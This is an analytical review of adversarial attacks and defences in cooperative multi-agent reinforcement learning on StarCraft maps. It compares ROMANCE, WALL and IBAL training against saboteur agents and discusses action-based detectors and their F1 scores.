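*ROMAX* (2021) describes a multi-agent method as "certifiably robust" but tests it against opponents with unfamiliar strategies. In a predator–prey game, the method's combined score for playing both sides was −0.05, compared with −1.53 for an older robust method and −2.19 for ordinary MADDPG. These results don't guarantee that it would withstand false observations in StarCraft.

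### ROMANCE: practising with unreliable teammates

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROMANCE, which comes close to the first of the 2020 proposals. During training, an attacker can take over any agent for one step or wait. The agent it takes over must follow the local-worst rule, so the attacker learns only which agent to attack and when.

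A limit on the number of strikes per battle leaves the team a chance to win. To stop the attacker from using them all at the start, ROMANCE penalises it for striking more often than a reference policy would:

$$\max_v \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-R_t - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(v(\cdot \mid s_t, k_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here *v* gives the probability of striking each agent or waiting, *k* is the number of strikes left, and *p*<sub>ref</sub> puts most of its probability on waiting. The best policy under this objective makes each choice with probability proportional to *p*<sub>ref</sub> exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the attacker's estimate of future reward.

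For example, suppose *p*<sub>ref</sub> waits 90% of the time and strikes each of five agents 2% of the time. With λ at 1, the attacker becomes more likely to strike a particular agent than to wait only when its Q-value for the strike exceeds its Q-value for waiting by more than ln(0.90/0.02), or about 3.8. It therefore strikes mainly when a strike does unusual damage.

A team trained against one attacker may learn to handle only that attacker. ROMANCE keeps a set of attackers, selected for how much harm they do and how differently they behave from one another. The team trains against some of them, the attackers then train against the improved team, and the cycle repeats. Yuan and colleagues report robustness on SMAC comparable to or better than that of other methods.

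### Hardened teams against the original attack

Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on both ordinary and ROMANCE-trained QMIX teams. Each cell in this table gives the ordinary team's win rate first and the ROMANCE-trained team's second. AMI directly controls one fixed agent.

| Map | No attack | Original attack | AMI | AdapAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% → 91% | 25% → 29% | 17% → 19% | 0% → 0% |
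| 8m | 100% → 94% | 32% → 37% | 25% → 22% | 0% → 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 100% → 90% | 43% → 38% | 36% → 33% | 22% → 24% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% → 84% | 47% → 45% | 39% → 37% | 28% → 29% |

On average across the four maps, ROMANCE raised the win rate under the original attack by half a percentage point and lowered the win rate without an attack by almost nine points. The individual differences under attack are small and go in both directions, so they look like chance.

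One reason is that ROMANCE replaces the victim's action after the network has chosen it and never alters an observation. The training therefore doesn't specifically teach the network to make the same choice when its input is false. An attacker with the weights may still be able to steer the victim as easily as before.

Sensitivity to false observations cannot fully explain why ROMANCE did not help, because ROMANCE also failed to help against AMI, which does not depend on that sensitivity. These teams also failed at the second aim, which ROMANCE was designed to achieve.

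The limit on strikes probably matters here. In ROMANCE's training, victims act badly only occasionally and then resume fighting, whereas AMI and the original attack control the victim throughout the battle. A team can learn to cover for a teammate's brief mistake without learning to win after that teammate has stopped helping. Training against ROMANCE's local-worst actions may also prepare a team poorly for a trained attacker's planned sabotage.

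The hardened teams may also have been poor examples of the method. On 1c3s5z, Chen and colleagues' ROMANCE team won 91% of its battles without an attack, while ROMANCE teams in a 2026 comparison averaged 99%. Yuan and colleagues have published trained teams for 2s3z, both ordinary and ROMANCE, so other researchers could run the original attack on both kinds without training a new team.

### Learning to fight without a teammate

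*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that attacks on one agent make training too easy, because the others adapt by helping it. Its Wolfpack attack targets one agent and then others, such as those whose behaviour changes most in response. Its defence, WALL, trains a team against this sequence of attacks.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a different training method, IBAL. It splits the team into two groups, hides each group from the other and makes agents in the smaller group act in ways that have little influence on the rest. To hide a group, IBAL estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and sets to zero the features of an agent's observation that reveal most about what the other group is doing.

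On 2s3z, the smaller group contains one agent in about half the training battles and none in the rest. IBAL hides 32 of that agent's features, the same number that describe its four teammates, and the attacker replaces its action at every step. In the maps the paper examines closely, these actions usually make the unit retreat. The rest of the team therefore practises with a teammate that leaves and cannot be seen, much like the Stalker under the original attack.

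The same paper compared several training methods on 2s3z. Its FGSM attack perturbed one random agent per step by 0.1. "Forced actions" is ROMANCE's own attack. In the last column, one random unit was out of action. The figures are averages over five training seeds:

| Training | No attack | FGSM | Forced actions | IBAL's attack | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97.6% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
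| Random observation noise | 98.2% | 89.3% | 53.1% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| FGSM | 96.5% | 95.7% | 62.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| ROMANCE | 97.9% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| WALL | 98.9% | 86.7% | 87.5% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| IBAL | 99.5% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 78.7% | 81.7% |

FGSM training gave the best protection against false observations but very little against a missing member. Training against bad actions gave only partial protection against false observations. ROMANCE raised the win rate under FGSM by 18 points on this map, but on 3m the rate fell from 76% to 72%. On both maps, training with plain random noise protected teams against FGSM better than ROMANCE did.

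The last column comes close to the control missing from the 2020 experiment. An ordinary QMIX team won no battles with a unit disabled, so on this map it can lose every battle without a saboteur. The IBAL team won 81.7% under the same condition, so four units are often strong enough to beat five. If each unit was equally likely to be disabled, the IBAL team must have won at least 54% of its battles without a Stalker, even if it won every battle without a Zealot. Lack of practice at fighting with four units therefore explains much of the ordinary team's failure.

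The 81.7% may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the size of the smaller group partly from results on this same test. But the gap over every other method is at least about 73 points, far too large for that choice to explain.

IBAL is therefore the most promising of these defences against the effects of the original attack. But nobody in these tests trained a new saboteur to beat it. The attacks used different random seeds from training, but IBAL's own attack still followed the strategy the team had practised against. A saboteur that learned from battles with the IBAL team might find that desertion no longer works and stay to lure its teammates instead. The FGSM test also chose a new victim at every step, so it could not lead one Stalker away.

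### What ordinary training settings change

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, examined how much robustness depends on routine training choices. It used 18 tasks involving robotic hands, groups of drones, traffic and power grids. For each task, the researchers trained teams with 34 settings and five random seeds per setting, then evaluated each team in 27 ways, for a total of 82,620 experiments.

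The evaluations tested each team against 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. They measured performance first while the disturbance continued, which the study calls robustness, and then starting from the situation the disturbance had left behind, which it calls resilience.

Three of its findings concern common settings:

- **Parameter sharing**, in which all agents use the same weights, often reduced performance, robustness and resilience. In extra tests on standard benchmarks, sharing helped only on SMAC. The study recommends it for agents of the same kind, which leaves the choice less clear for a mixed team of Stalkers and Zealots.
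- **Early stopping** helped. The researchers kept the version of each team with the best combined score for performance, robustness and resilience instead of the last one. Selecting on those scores makes some improvement on them almost automatic.
- **A higher learning rate for the critic** than for the policy improved all three measures. QMIX has no separate policy network, so this advice does not transfer directly to the team in the original attack.

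Choosing the best settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 52.6%, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. But training a better team helped less as disturbances became more severe. An attack that cuts the win rate from 99% to 0% is about as severe as possible, so good settings alone are unlikely to stop it.

The study found that robustness to one disturbance need not carry over to another. It based this on comparing bad actions with bad observations, and disturbances to all agents with disturbances to one. The evidence from the first comparison is stronger. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the statistical test for that comparison implies 156 data points, so it probably counted each pair twice. Correcting this would roughly halve the test statistic, but the result would still be significant. The result for one agent versus all was only just significant, and might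 not be after a similar correction.

### Detecting the victim by its actions

Monitoring develops the other idea from 2020. Chen and colleagues tested a detector that Kazari, Shereen and Dán proposed in 2023. It predicts how likely each agent is to take each action, then uses those predictions to score how normal its behaviour is. A simple score of this kind is the average surprise over the last *n* steps:

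$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t -\log \hat{p}(a_t)$$

If the detector gives a Stalker a 90% chance of attacking and a 2% chance of moving away, attacking scores 0.1 and moving away scores 3.9. One surprising action is weak evidence, since good teams sometimes make unusual moves, but several in a row are more suspicious.

The detector must base its prediction on the true state or on other agents' observations. The victim's network responds normally to the false observation it receives, so a detector given the same observation would see the victim's action as normal. However, teammates on StarCraft maps do not directly observe each other's actions, and they soon lose sight of an agent that leaves the group.

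Chen and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Detection scores for the original attack were 0.66 on 1c3s5z, 0.69 on 8m, 0.61 on bane_vs_bane and 0.62 on 27m_vs_30m. AdapAM was harder to detect, with scores of 0.36–0.59, perhaps because it spreads the unusual actions over several victims. All these tests used ordinary teams.

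A score of 0.67 could mean that one alarm in three is false and the detector misses one attack in three. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they counted battles or individual actions, so the scores don't show whether the detector would be useful in battle. If they counted battles and half were under attack, a detector that always raises the alarm would also score 0.67. If they counted individual actions in a nine-agent team with one victim, flagging every action would score only 0.2.

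None of the attackers was trained to avoid the detector either. Someone who knew about the detector could train an attacker with a penalty for surprising actions, much like the one in OWR. That attacker would do less damage, but the tests do not show how much less.

### What the team could do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the team can do something better than let the victim keep acting. The simplest response is to disable the victim, but an ordinary QMIX team on 2s3z wins no battles with one unit disabled. A team trained with IBAL could disable the victim and still win most of its battles.

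Another option is to keep the unit fighting but ignore its observations. Teammates could send it their view of the battle, although standard QMIX agents have no channel for this. On a predictable map such as 2s3z, the unit could switch to a memorised sequence of moves, which false observations cannot affect.

False alarms can also lower a team's win rate. If the team wrongly shut down a healthy unit at the start of one battle in ten, then at the win rates in the 2026 comparison, an ordinary team's win rate would fall by about ten percentage points and an IBAL team's by about two. Late alarms are also a problem, because the victim in the 2020 replays left its team at the start of the battle. By the time a detector has recorded enough unusual actions to raise an alarm, the other four may already have lost units they needed to win.
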